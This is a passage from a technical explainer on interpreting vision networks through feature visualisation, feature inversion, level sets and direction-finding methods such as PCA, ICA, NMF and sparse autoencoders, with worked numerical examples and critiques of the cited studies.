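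q(x) ∝ p(x) e^(βs(x))

where a higher m requires a larger β. A diffusion model stands in for p. At each denoising step, EnergyDPS predicts the finished image, computes the gradient of the activation for that prediction, and nudges the noisy image along it. Both the diffusion model and the network under study stay fixed.

The formula shows how much extra activation offsets a lower probability under the prior. With β = 1, an image 100 times less probable than another must have an activation 4.6 higher to appear equally often, since ln 100 ≈ 4.6. If the prior makes clocks 100 times as common as plain drawn curves, a curve detector's pictures will mostly show clocks unless its activation is at least 4.6 higher for plain curves.

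EnergyDPS also draws samples from q instead of searching for the single best image. This matters because the most probable image may not look like any typical image. If an image's 150,000 values were independent Gaussians, the most probable image would be uniform grey, but typical images would be about 387 standard deviations away from it.

Zhou and colleagues tested their method, EnergyDPS, on 100 sparse autoencoder features of DINOv3, a recent vision network, after tuning each method to reach a similar activation. On QualiCLIP, an automatic score of image quality, EnergyDPS averaged 0.58, MACO 0.42 and DiffExplainer 0.33. On NRQM, another image-quality score, EnergyDPS barely beat DiffExplainer, by 6.78 to 6.75, and MACO scored 4.49. The DiffExplainer figures come from a competitor, and the comparison leaves out DEXTER. Both scores also measure how an image looks, so a prior that added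 attractive but irrelevant scenery could do well on them. Zhou and colleagues warn that a natural-image prior may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

### A prior inside the class score

It might seem that a picture made without any prior would at least be free of this problem. For class scores, there is an argument that it isn't. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start by treating the scores S as defining a joint probability for an image x and a class c:

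p(x, c) = e^(S_c(x)) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the joint probability of image and class by its sum over all classes gives back the softmax, so this reading fits every probability the classifier outputs. If all classes are equally common, log p(x|c) equals S_c(x) plus a constant. Gradient ascent on a class score then climbs towards the most probable image of the class under a density model implicit in the classifier. Adding the right amount of noise at each step would turn the ascent into Langevin sampling, a standard way to draw random samples from a density. In this view, jitter acts as a kind of noise, and an explicit image prior biases the sampling towards natural images.

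A little algebra shows where the hidden prior sits:

S_c(x) = log p(c|x) + log Σ e^(S_k(x))

A class's score before the softmax is the sum of two terms. The first is the log of the probability that the classifier assigns to the class. The second is the log of the summed exponentials of all the class scores, which is the same for every class and acts as a prior over images. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first class's score of 2 splits into −0.41 and 2.41. Adding any function g(x) of the image x to all the scores changes the second term but leaves every probability unchanged. If g measured how green an image is, gradient ascent on a class score could make the picture for every class greener, although g would have no effect on any classification.

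Srinivas and Fleuret support this with an experiment on four versions of an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They trained one normally, one with a penalty on large gradients, one to bring its implicit density closer to the data, and one to push it further away. They then tested whether an independent classifier could recognise images made by gradient ascent on each network's scores.

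| Training | Accuracy on real images | Ascent images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Density closer to the data | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Density further from the data | 74.9% | 16.4% |

The network with the least recognisable pictures classified real images better than one whose pictures were over four times as recognisable, so recognisable pictures are weak evidence about how a network tells classes apart.

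The argument shows that someone could add an arbitrary g, but not that ordinary training produces one, and Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why normal networks give pictures as orderly as they do. Maximising log p(c|x) also removes the shared term, though an explicit prior then usually takes its place. Most importantly for hidden units, the argument relies on the softmax output staying the same when all the scores shift by the same amount. Later layers depend on a hidden unit's actual value, so adding g to that value can change the network's outputs.

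### What realism does to the evidence

Suppose that a prior matched natural images perfectly and that a unit responded to birds and to nothing else. Let b describe the bird in an image and c the rest of the scene. Since the activation depends only on b, the EnergyDPS formula becomes

q(b, c) ∝ p(b) e^(βs(b)) × p(c|b)

The last factor is the ordinary probability of a scene given the bird. If 60 per cent of photographs of such birds include a branch, 60 per cent of the generated pictures will too, even though the unit ignores branches. Like natural examples, the pictures then mix features that activate the unit with features that merely accompany them. Optimisation with a very strong prior can still find higher activations than a fixed collection contains, but it loses much of its ability to separate these two kinds of feature.

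A high activation doesn't show that the unit responds to every detail of the picture either. Zhou and colleagues made four images for one feature while also steering them towards a fixed text prompt, which each image matched more closely than the last. The feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, but the content changed markedly. Such a picture shows that the whole image excites the unit, but any claim about one part of it needs a separate test.

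### Testing one element of a picture

The easiest test is to visualise the same unit with a different prior. If the branch appears with a diffusion model but not with MACO at a similar activation, it probably came from the diffusion model. Agreement between priors is weaker evidence that a feature came from the unit, because the 2016 generator, MACO's magnitudes and VITAL's references all come from ImageNet or similar photographs.

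Generating pictures for unrelated units with the same prior gives a baseline. If grass appears as often in those pictures, or in samples with β = 0, it is weak evidence about the unit under study. For something that usually accompanies the main object, the right baseline is how often it appears in photographs of that object. If 60 per cent of those photographs include a branch, a branch in 60 per cent of the generated pictures would be unremarkable, but 90 per cent would suggest that branches also raise the activation.

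MACO makes a rough map of the unit's influence on the picture, using gradients it already computes during the ascent. It averages the gradient at each pixel over the whole ascent and makes areas with small averages transparent, since the unit had little influence there. The map shows where the unit was sensitive during the ascent, but not which property of those areas mattered.

A more direct test is to edit the element out of the picture x to get x′, then measure the drop in activation, a(x) − a(x′), or, for a direction, the drop in the coordinate along it. A grey rectangle shouldn't be the only replacement, because its edges may excite the unit. Trying several fillings helps, as does removing an unrelated area of the same size as a comparison.

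In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe optimising images to make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The resulting images showed branches with no birds. When the researchers edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the network's caption still mentioned a bird, so the branch alone was enough to produce that response.

A small drop in activation after removal can also mislead. If a unit responds to the stronger of two eyes, erasing either one may change nothing, although the unit depends entirely on eyes. Erasing both would reveal this dependence. Another test is to paste a single eye into an image that barely activates the unit and check whether the activation rises.

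## How is a chosen point in activation space turned into a picture?

Activation maximisation ends at the top of a unit's range, so it can't supply the other pictures in a row. For those, the researcher chooses the point first. A row along a direction v usually consists of the points

a(t) = μ + t v

where μ is the average activation vector, v has length 1 and t is the coordinate measured from the average. The coordinates along all the other directions stay at their averages. Feature inversion then searches for an image x whose activation vector h(x) matches the target a(t).

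At t = 0 the target is μ for every direction, so all the rows for a layer pass through the same point. The pictures at that point can differ only because of random starts and settings. The size of those differences is a baseline for judging whether a change along a row is large enough to need explaining.

### Matching by squared distance

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, ran a photograph through a network and kept only its activation vector a. They then started from random noise and searched by gradient descent for

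x* = argmin ‖h(x) − a‖² / ‖a‖² + λR(x)

where R is an image prior and λ sets its weight. Several layers of the network turned out to retain photographically accurate information about the original.

The main prior was a variant of total variation. The usual version, which takes a square root at each pixel, left bright spikes at the positions sampled by pooling. Removing the root makes the penalty a sum of squared differences, which eliminated the spikes but blurred edges. A jump of 1 between two neighbouring pixels adds 1 to the penalty in either version. Spreading that jump over four steps of 0.25 still adds 1 with the root but only 0.25 without it, so minimising the penalty without the root tends to produce gradual changes.

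Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, use the same procedure for activation maximisation by replacing the distance with a negative dot product. Multiplying out the squared distance shows how the two are related:

‖h − a‖² = ‖h‖² − 2 h · a + ‖a‖²

The last term is constant, so minimising the distance means maximising the dot product with a penalty on the length of h. As h grows along a, the dot product rises without limit, while the distance falls to zero at h = a and then rises again, which lets feature inversion stop at a chosen level.

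Mahendran and Vedaldi took their targets from photographs, so at least one image matched each target exactly. A computed point may not match any image. For example, if the average in a two-unit layer is (1, 0.5) and the direction is (0.8, −0.6), the point at t = 2 is (2.6, −0.7). No image can produce this point after ReLU, which never outputs a negative number. The closest vector ReLU can output is (2.6, 0). If researchers report the remaining distance to the target beside each picture, readers can see which targets the search missed.

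### Matching the angle instead

In their 2020 work on tuning dimensions, Dey and colleagues maximised the average cosine similarity between the target and the activation vectors at all positions of the layer:

x* = argmax (1/WH) Σᵢ Σⱼ (a · hᵢⱼ(x)) / (‖a‖ ‖hᵢⱼ(x)‖)

Here W and H are the width and height of the layer, and hᵢⱼ(x) is the activation vector at position (i, j). Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way, whatever their lengths.

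Because the sum covers every position, optimisation pushes them all towards the same activation vector, which tends to fill the picture with a repeated pattern. Dey and colleagues tried matching the target at only one position and found the results harder to interpret. But some targets can't be matched fully at every position. For example, an edge with its dark side on the left can't run through the centre of every overlapping receptive field at once, so the best image is a compromise.

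*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* combines the angle with the dot product. Its objective at one position is

(h · a)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖a‖)ⁿ

which equals the dot product multiplied by the nth power of the cosine similarity. The table compares the objectives for a target of (3, 1) in a two-unit layer, with n = 4.

| Activation vector of the image | Squared distance (lower is better) | Dot product | Cosine similarity | Dot product × cosine⁴ |
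|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| (6, 2) | 10 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| (4, 0) | 2 | 12 | 0.95 | 9.7 |

Only the squared distance gives the exact match the best score. The dot product gives (4, 0) a higher score than the target, even though unit B is inactive there. Adding the cosine factor reverses that order, but (6, 2) still scores twice as high as the target. An atlas picture therefore shows an exaggerated form of the activation vector and can't show one particular level of activation.

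The atlas also whitens the activation space, rescaling it so that activations vary equally in all directions. The code does this by replacing the target a with Sa, where S is the inverse of the matrix of average products of every pair of units' activations. If unit A's activation has an average square of 100, unit B's has an average square of 1, and their average product is zero, a target of (10, 2) becomes (0.1, 2). B now dominates because 2 is a high activation for B, while 10 is ordinary for A. For an h of fixed length, the objective is then highest when h points along Sa instead of a, so the picture emphasises what is unusual about a. Carter and colleagues found that whitening can improve the pictures but did not fully understand why.

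*Simple Activation Atlas*, a code notebook for reproducing the atlas, matches the target only at the centre of the layer. It replaces any cosine below 0.1 with 0.1 and uses the fourth power. But the code averages the products over the layer's 512 channels instead of adding them, and it never divides by the length of the target, Sa. The value it uses as the cosine is therefore ‖Sa‖ cos θ / 512, where θ is the angle between h and Sa. This value can't exceed 0.1 unless Sa is longer than 51.2. For any shorter Sa, the objective is a dot product times a constant, so the angle gets no extra weight.

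### What cosine similarity discards

Because cosine similarity ignores length, a row made with it depends only on how the angle of a(t) changes. The simplest case to work out is a direction v perpendicular to the average μ. Then μ and t v are the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, and a(t) makes an angle with μ of

θ(t) = arctan(t / ‖μ‖)

With ‖μ‖ = 5, equal steps of 5 in the coordinate give these targets:

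| Coordinate t | Angle from μ | Change from the previous point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | – |
| 5 | 45° | 45° |
| 10 | 63.4° | 18.4° |
| 15 | 71.6° | 8.1° |
| 20 | 76.0° | 4.4° |

The first step turns the target ten times as far as the last. The angle never reaches 90°, so all points beyond t = 20 fall within the remaining 14°. Pictures towards the end of such a row will look more and more alike, even if the network responds quite differently to images at those coordinates. A viewer could mistake this for a sign that the unit has reached its limit. To turn the target by equal angles, the researcher could place the points at t = 5 tan θ, with θ rising in equal steps.

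If μ is not perpendicular to v, the pattern is the same but its centre moves. The angle changes fastest where a(t) is shortest, which may be some way from t = 0.

Squared distance doesn't compress the row like this, since the distance between two points on it always equals the difference between their coordinates. But Mahendran and Vedaldi's division by ‖a‖² has a related effect. In the same example, ‖a‖² is 25 at the centre and 425 at t = 20. Missing the target by one unit therefore adds one-seventeenth as much to the loss at the far end, while the image prior's weight stays the same. The prior has more influence on the outer pictures unless the researcher adjusts λ.

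In the most extreme case, the row has no offset, so a(t) = t v. All the points with t above 0 then lie on one ray from the origin, and cosine similarity gives them the same target. At t = 0 the formula divides zero by zero, so it gives no target.

This may explain why Dey and colleagues saw no meaningful variation along any of the factors they found with non-negative matrix factorisation, one of several methods they tried for finding directions. It builds each activation vector by adding up factors that contain no negative numbers, and they suggested that the ban on negative coordinates might be responsible. Another possible reason is that this kind of factorisation doesn't subtract an average. Scaling one factor while the others are zero therefore produces exactly the row a(t) = t v, so every picture in that row would have the same target, whatever the factor had captured.

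That explanation is an inference that assumes Dey and colleagues set the other coordinates to zero. Holding the other factors at their average values would restore an offset and might bring the variation back. Repeating the row with squared distance would be a less clear test. In a network of ReLU units that add no constants, doubling an image's contrast doubles every activation, so a point twice as far along the ray may simply produce a picture with more contrast. A row that changed only in contrast would not show whether the factor is uninformative.

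The same problem affects single units, because activations of 1 and 10 in one unit are the same target under cosine similarity when all other units are at zero. A row of pictures for a single unit needs either squared distance or realistic values for the rest of the layer.

### Looking up the nearest patches

A researcher can also skip optimisation and search a dataset for patches whose activation vectors lie closest to the target. Dey and colleagues had adopted this approach by 2025, when they revised and retitled their 2020 paper. For each point in a row, they show several patches with the smallest distances ‖h − a(t)‖, each the size of the receptive field. They also record pre-activations, so targets with negative entries can now be reached in principle. They have published such rows for AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, two ResNets and a vision transformer.

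Their reason for using distance is that maximisation makes it harder to isolate one direction. Splitting the squared distance into two parts shows why:

‖h − a(t)‖² = (s − t)² + d²

Here s is the patch's coordinate along v, measured from the average, and d is its distance from the line that the row lies on. Maximisation selects for a large s, whatever the value of d, so the patch it selects may also be extreme in many other ways. Minimising the distance to the chosen point keeps both parts of that distance small.

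The vectors (3, 1), (1.8, 2.6) and (3.75, 0) all have a coordinate of 3 along the direction (0.8, 0.6). If the row runs in that direction through the average, (1, 0.5), its point with coordinate 3 is (2.52, 1.64). The three vectors are 0.8, 1.2 and 2.05 away from that point, so a search by distance returns (3, 1), while a search by coordinate alone gives a three-way tie.

This argument favours matching over maximising, however the researcher gets the images. Feature inversion with squared distance also fixes the other coordinates. Using photographs guarantees that the network's response belongs to a natural image, but it brings back the problem of the bird and the branch.

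In a large layer, the patch nearest to the target point can still be far from it along v, the direction the row is meant to show. If the 512 coordinates were independent with a variance of 1, a patch that matched a target of t = 4 exactly along v would still have a typical squared distance of 511 from the other coordinates, with a standard deviation of about 32. A patch with s = 0 adds only 16 to its squared distance by missing the target along v, so ordinary variation in the other coordinates can outweigh the miss. Since patches with s near 4 are very rare, many of the nearest ones would fall well short. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, which makes the problem milder. Printing each patch's value of s beneath it would show how well the row covers the intended range.

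### One point, many images

Even a perfect match leaves most of the image undetermined. An image has roughly 150,000 values, but the last layer of an ImageNet classifier before the softmax has only 1,000, so matching that layer exactly still generally leaves more than 149,000 dimensions in which the image can change. Mahendran and Vedaldi show five different reconstructions from one such set of 1,000 numbers, all of which give practically the same network output. They see the aim of inversion as studying this whole class of images, because the differences within it show what the layer has discarded.

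Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, summarise the class in one picture instead. They train a second network to turn activation vectors back into ImageNet photographs with as little squared pixel error as possible. For a given vector, the best answer under that error is the average of all natural images that could have produced it:

f(a) = E[x | h(x) = a]

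The picture is an average of the images, so its blur indicates how much they vary. If half of them had an apple on the left and half had it on the right, the average would show two faint apples. Once trained, the network takes about 5 milliseconds per picture, compared with the 6 seconds reported for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search.

The two methods seem to give conflicting evidence about what the late layers of AlexNet retain. Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures are sharper but lose the colours and positions of objects, while Dosovitskiy and Brox roughly recover both, even from the final class probabilities. This may be because colour and position make only small differences to the activation vector. A search that minimises distance can get close to the vector without matching those differences, whereas a trained network can learn to decode them. If so, a detail that varies between inverted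 images may still be present in the layer. However, the trained network has learned only from the vectors of real photographs, and a point far out along a direction may resemble none of them.

A third approach is to make several sharp pictures of the same target and push them apart with the diversity term from *Feature Visualization*. The term works on each picture's Gram matrix, a table M with one entry for each pair of channels, added up over all positions p:

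Mᵢⱼ = Σₚ hᵢ(p) hⱼ(p)

The term compares the tables of every two pictures k and l, treating each table as one long vector:

C = −Σₖ Σ_{l≠k} (Mₖ · Mₗ) / (‖Mₖ‖ ‖Mₗ‖)

The ascent then maximises C together with the usual objective. In a layer with two channels and two positions, one picture might activate both channels at the same position, while another might activate them at different positions. If each of these activations is 1, the first picture's table is all ones and the second's has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the similarity between the tables is 0.71.

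For channel 97 of layer mixed4a, the term produced four facets, all of them curved patterns.

The diversity term conflicts with Dey and colleagues' objective if both are computed in the target layer. If an image matches the target's angle perfectly at every position, each of its activation vectors is a multiple of a, so its Gram matrix is a multiple of the matrix with entries aᵢaⱼ. Any two perfect matches therefore have a similarity of 1, and two images can only count as diverse if at least one matches the target imperfectly. Computing the diversity term in an earlier layer avoids this conflict, because images that agree in the target layer can still differ there.

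Facets can also come from the data. *Feature Visualization* describes how Wei and colleagues grouped the activations of training images into clusters and optimised a picture for the centre of each. This can separate types more naturally than a diversity term does, but it may be less helpful for predicting how a network behaves on different data. It also avoids a problem with averaging, which can give a vector that no patch produces. If half the patches give (4, 0) and half give (0, 4), their average is (2, 2). A picture of μ or of a cell in an activation atlas may likewise blend facets that never occur together.

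### Fixing only the response

Feature inversion specifies the whole activation vector. For a single unit, a researcher may instead ask for every image that produces a given response, and leave the rest of the layer free. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, call this collection a level set, by analogy with a contour line on a map:

Ω_c = {x : f(x) = c}

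where f(x) is the response to image x and c is the chosen level. The images that fall in the right level set for every unit of a layer are the ones that feature inversion looks for.

Wang and Ponce first studied level sets in monkey visual areas V1, V4 and the posterior inferotemporal cortex, the last of the three in the visual processing chain. For each recording site, they used the measured firing rate to search the codes of an image generator for an image that excited the site strongly. They then showed the animal a regular grid of images from a two-dimensional surface around that peak, interpolated the responses into a smooth map, and drew its contours at 21 levels evenly spaced between the lowest and highest values.

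One contour around a peak was easy to interpret. A site in the inferotemporal cortex responded most strongly to a reddish-pink round object. Along the contour at 80 per cent of the maximum response, the object's colour passed through the whole circle of hues while its shape stayed roughly the same. Photographs of an orange, a green apple and brown toast also excited the site, which suggests that colour mattered little. A viewer who saw only one picture from this contour might have thought its colour was part of what the site responds to. Wang and Ponce found many other contours hard to describe.

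Across 90 maps, the contours near a peak were generally closed loops, and at lower levels they stretched and broke up. Sites in the inferotemporal cortex more often had a single isolated peak, while sites in V1 more often had several. However, each map covers only a two-dimensional slice of a 4,096-dimensional code space, so peaks that look separate on the map may connect outside it.

Artificial units allow a broader search. Wang and Ponce used a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples and looked for codes z that minimise

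|f(G(z)) − c| + β D(G(z), x̂)

where G is the generator, x̂ is an image at a peak and D estimates how different two images look to a person. A positive β favours images that resemble the peak image, and a negative β favours images that differ from it. They ran 792,000 searches for 360 units at 11 levels, some starting from the peak and others from random codes.

At the same response level, searches from random starts ended at images further from x̂ than searches that began at the peak. The ratio of these distances averaged about 1.5 and 1.6 for two groups of units in the middle of the network, and it was larger in later layers. Wang and Ponce conclude that most level sets consist of separate pieces around different peaks. This conclusion depends on a search from the peak being able to explore its whole piece, because a search that got stuck would make a connected set look divided.

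The starting point of each search may matter a great deal for a row of pictures. If the search at every level has a new random start, neighbouring pictures may come from different peaks, and the viewer could mistake the jump between them for an effect of the level. Starting each search from the neighbouring picture makes this less likely. *Feature Visualization* deals with a similar problem when blending from one unit to another by letting the pictures share part of their underlying description and rewarding similar activations in lower layers. These measures make a row easier to follow, but they can also hide a real change in what the unit responds to. A second row that starts from a different peak would help to reveal such a change.

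## How are the directions found, and does the choice change what can be read?

Researchers can make a row of pictures for any direction in activation space, and even a small layer has infinitely many directions. Single units are the obvious candidates because finding them takes no further calculation. Researchers have disagreed since 2013 about whether single units are also easier to understand than other directions.

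### Are single units special?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched held-out images for those with the highest coordinate h(x) · v, using both single units and random directions as v. They tested AlexNet and a small network trained on handwritten digits. The top images for random directions seemed to have as much in common as those for units. One random direction in the digit network gave high values to digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in individual units.

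"Intriguing properties of neural networks" judges its images by eye, and some of its labels are generous. It describes one random direction as responding to a straight stroke at the top or a round one at the bottom. The pictures for that direction are nearly all 5s, which have both strokes.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this kind of judgement with a count. They assembled a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions. They then enlarged the unit's activation map to the size of the image, marked the area M above the threshold, and compared it with the area L that carries a concept's label:

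IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The areas are totals over the whole dataset. If M covers 1,000 pixels, L covers 800 and they share 100, the IoU is 100/1,700, or 0.059. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector of its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04, so an overlap this small would be enough. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector.

"Network Dissection" counted the concepts detected by the 256 units of conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. It then applied a random rotation Q to the activation space, which replaced the units with 256 random perpendicular directions. The number of detected concepts fell by 80 per cent, and partial rotations caused smaller falls. The rotation destroys no information, since the rest of the network could undo it by multiplying by the transpose of Q.

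In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on two more AlexNets, and the count dropped in both. They also retrained the last layers of a network on rotated activations. The retrained network reached 51.7 per cent accuracy, against 51.9 per cent for the same retraining without rotation.

The same work suggests how the two findings fit together. For some concepts, such as heads, the strongest patches for a rotated direction looked highly consistent, but the direction matched the concept less well over the whole dataset. This can happen, for example, in a layer where unit A responds to eyes and unit B to wheels. A clear eye might give (10, 0) and a clear wheel (0, 10). Along the direction (0.8, 0.6), the eye has a coordinate of 8 and the wheel 6. If the dataset has at least nine clear eyes, the top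 nine patches will all show eyes, and the direction will look like an eye detector. The wheels rank a little lower, so they will show up only in a measure that covers more of the data. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the strongest responses and acknowledged that their analysis didn't explain what happens for other inputs.

A common explanation for the units' advantage is that functions such as ReLU act on each unit separately. ReLU turns (3, −1) into (3, 0), and it would cut off something different if the axes were rotated first. The units' axes therefore affect the network's calculation in a way that random axes don't. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal argument for this explanation.

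The rotation experiment shows that units do better than random directions, but not that they do better than carefully chosen ones. It also doesn't count directions that follow concepts outside its list of 1,197.

### Four ways to choose directions

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average activation vector and finds the direction along which the coordinates vary most:

v₁ = argmax Var(h · v), with ‖v‖ = 1

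The next component is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to v₁, and the process can continue until there are as many components as units. In the earlier two-unit example, the activations were (4, 0), (3, 1), (1, 3) and (0, 4) as a line turned from horizontal to vertical. The two numbers always add up to 4, so all the variance lies along (0.71, −0.71), and that direction is the first PCA component. In a real layer, a component can have a large variance and still mix several concepts.

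Independent component analysis (ICA) treats activation vectors as mixtures of separate sources. It looks for directions whose coordinates are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one coordinate doesn't help predict another. A sum of independent quantities is usually closer to a normal distribution than the quantities themselves, so common versions of ICA search for coordinates that are as far from normal as possible. The directions needn't be perpendicular.

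Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates the table of activations A, which has one row per patch, by the product of two smaller tables:

minimise ‖A − ZDᵀ‖, with Z ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0

Each column of D is a direction, and each row of Z gives the amounts of these directions in one patch. No entry can be negative, so the directions can only add and never cancel. For example, patches of fur might give (2, 1, 0), patches of grass (0, 1, 2) and patches with both (2, 2, 2). Two factors, one for fur and one for grass, rebuild all three vectors exactly. Their first principal component is (0.71, 0, −0.71), which contrasts fur with grass. A row of pictures along this component would run from fur to grass, while a row along an NMF factor would show more or less of one material.

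A sparse autoencoder learns its directions by training. An encoder turns the activation vector h into a long list of coordinates zᵢ, none of them negative, and a decoder adds up the matching directions dᵢ, usually with a constant, to produce a copy ĥ. A typical training objective is

minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

where the second term pushes most coordinates to zero. *SPARC* (2025) describes a second approach, called TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest coordinates. The choice affects the numbers along a direction as well as the direction itself. If h is 3 times a single learned direction of length 1, the penalised objective is (3 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the autoencoder reports a coordinate of 2.5 instead of 3.

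The list can contain many more directions than the layer has units. Researchers want a longer list because of superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) presents superposition as a leading explanation for units that respond to seemingly unrelated things. For example, a two-unit layer can hold three concepts along arrows 120 degrees apart, or at smaller angles if activations can't be negative. PCA can return only two perpendicular directions for that layer. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) reports that PCA found some important directions but failed to isolate single concepts, except in a few selected cases. It also warns that sparse directions may not make sense to people.

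Sparse autoencoders became popular through work on language models, and researchers have since used them on vision models too. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) applies them to the image encoder DINOv2, the image generator Stable Diffusion, and LLaVA, which handles both images and text.

When two directions aren't perpendicular, the dot product with one also picks up part of the other. Let d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and let a patch contain each of them once, which gives (1.6, 0.8). The dot product with d₁ is 1.6, although the patch contains d₁ only once, because d₂ contributes the other 0.6. The dot product with a different arrow, (1, −0.75), gives the correct amount, 1.6 − 0.6 = 1. A row of pictures for d₁ moves along d₁, but the observed coordinates that determine where the row should end are measured with (1, −0.75). ICA also has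 separate arrows for the direction and the coordinate, and in a sparse autoencoder the decoder supplies the direction and the encoder the coordinate.

### A test with known answers

To compare such methods, Dey and colleagues built an artificial layer in 2020 whose attributes they knew. It consisted of 28 Gabor filters, which match those in the first layer of InceptionV1 in number, size and spacing. A Gabor filter is a pattern of stripes that fades away from its centre:

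g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + y′²) / 2σ²) cos(2πfx′ + ψ)

Here x′ and y′ are the pixel positions x and y rotated by the angle θ, f is the frequency of the stripes, and ψ is their phase, which sets where the light and dark stripes fall. The width σ was 2 pixels for every filter. Dey and colleagues drew the other values at random, with frequencies from 0.2 to 0.3 cycles per pixel (a stripe pattern that repeats every 3.3 to 5 pixels), angles from 0 to 90 degrees and phases from −90 to 90 degrees. Since the filters differed only in frequency, angle and phase, a successful method should find a direction for each.

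Dey and colleagues tried PCA, ICA, NMF and locally linear embedding, which describes each point by its relation to its nearest neighbours. They collected activations from ImageNet photographs, a million of them in the standard set-up, and fitted each method with three components and again with six. They then made a row of pictures along each component and looked for the three attributes.

| Attribute | PCA | ICA | NMF | Locally linear embedding |
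|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | found | found | not found | not found |
| Angle | not found | found | not found | not found |
| Phase | found | found | not found | not found |

The results were the same for three and six components. Dey and colleagues suggest that PCA missed the angle because its components have to be perpendicular. This is more plausible because they used scikit-learn, whose version of ICA normally reduces the data to the leading principal components before looking for independent ones. With that setting, three-component PCA and three-component ICA work within the same three-dimensional space. PCA would then have kept the information about angle but placed its axes so that no single axis followed it.

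The rows for locally linear embedding changed a lot, with no apparent pattern, while those for NMF hardly changed. The NMF result may come from how the pictures were made, because a cosine objective can give every point in such a row the same target. Dey and colleagues left out deep learning methods because they wanted a method that was not sensitive to its settings.

### Real layers, judged by eye

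InceptionV1's features were learned rather than designed, so Dey and colleagues took the features they expected to find from a study by Olah and colleagues, who had sorted the units of the early layers into families by hand. This gave Dey and colleagues seven attributes to look for in each of the first two layers: the frequency, angle and phase of edges, and four colour contrasts. They fitted PCA and ICA with 16 components each.

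| Expected attribute | First layer, PCA | First layer, ICA | Second layer, PCA | Second layer, ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | not found | found | found | found |
| Angle | found | found | found | found |
| Phase | found | found | found | found |
| Green and purple | found | found | found | found |
| Orange and blue | found | found | found | found |
| Green and red | not found | found | not found | found |
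| Blue and red | found | found | found | found |

These results are weakened because Dey and colleagues judged the pictures themselves and knew what they hoped to find. They acknowledge that this invites confirmation bias. In response, they published the pictures they interpreted, along with an interactive demo, so that readers can judge for themselves.

This helps only up to a point. The appendix includes Gabor filter rows in which Dey and colleagues found nothing, but for InceptionV1 it shows only the rows they matched to an expected attribute, so readers can't see the others. Sixteen rows also give a hopeful viewer many chances to find seven attributes. A comparison set of 16 random directions would have shown how often such a viewer finds them anyway, which is a real concern given the experience of Szegedy and colleagues. Dey and colleagues also used the same list of attributes to compare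 variations of their method, so the final result isn't an independent test of the version they chose.

The approach is also hard to extend. Interpreting a row took about two minutes, so interpreting one for each unit in a 192-unit layer would take more than six hours. In later layers, no one has a comparable list of expected attributes to check the rows against.

### Variance and ordered rows in AlexNet

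By 2025, Dey and colleagues had replaced their own verdict with three measurements, which compare principal components with single units in AlexNet. They began with the share of the total variance that the first k directions explain:

share = Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ Var(cᵢ) / Σⱼ₌₁ⁿ Var(cⱼ)

where cᵢ is the coordinate along direction i and n is the number of units in the layer. In fc1, the first of AlexNet's fully connected layers, 42 principal components explain 80 per cent of the variance. Reaching the same share with single units takes the 2,782 that vary most.

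Principal components maximise explained variance by construction, so no other 42 perpendicular directions could explain more, and the units could at best have matched them. The size of the gap is still informative. If the units varied independently, the principal components would be the units themselves, and the two counts would be equal. A ratio of 66 to 1 means that the units of fc1 are strongly correlated, so someone who studies them one at a time will keep seeing the same variation.

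However, a large variance doesn't make a direction important to the network. A coordinate that typically varies by 10 contributes only 0.1 to the next layer if the weight there is 0.01, while one that varies by 1 contributes 2 if the weight is 2. Dey and colleagues therefore ran an ablation test, removing more and more directions from a layer and measuring accuracy on ImageNet. In most layers, removing the highest-variance principal components reduced accuracy more than removing the highest-variance units.

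This shows that the leading components affect what the network does. It is less clear that they matter more than units that account for the same variance, because removing leading components removes more variance than removing the same number of units. In fc1, taking out 42 components removes about as much variance as taking out 2,782 units. Comparing accuracies after removing equal amounts of variance would show whether the components have any advantage beyond the variance they carry.

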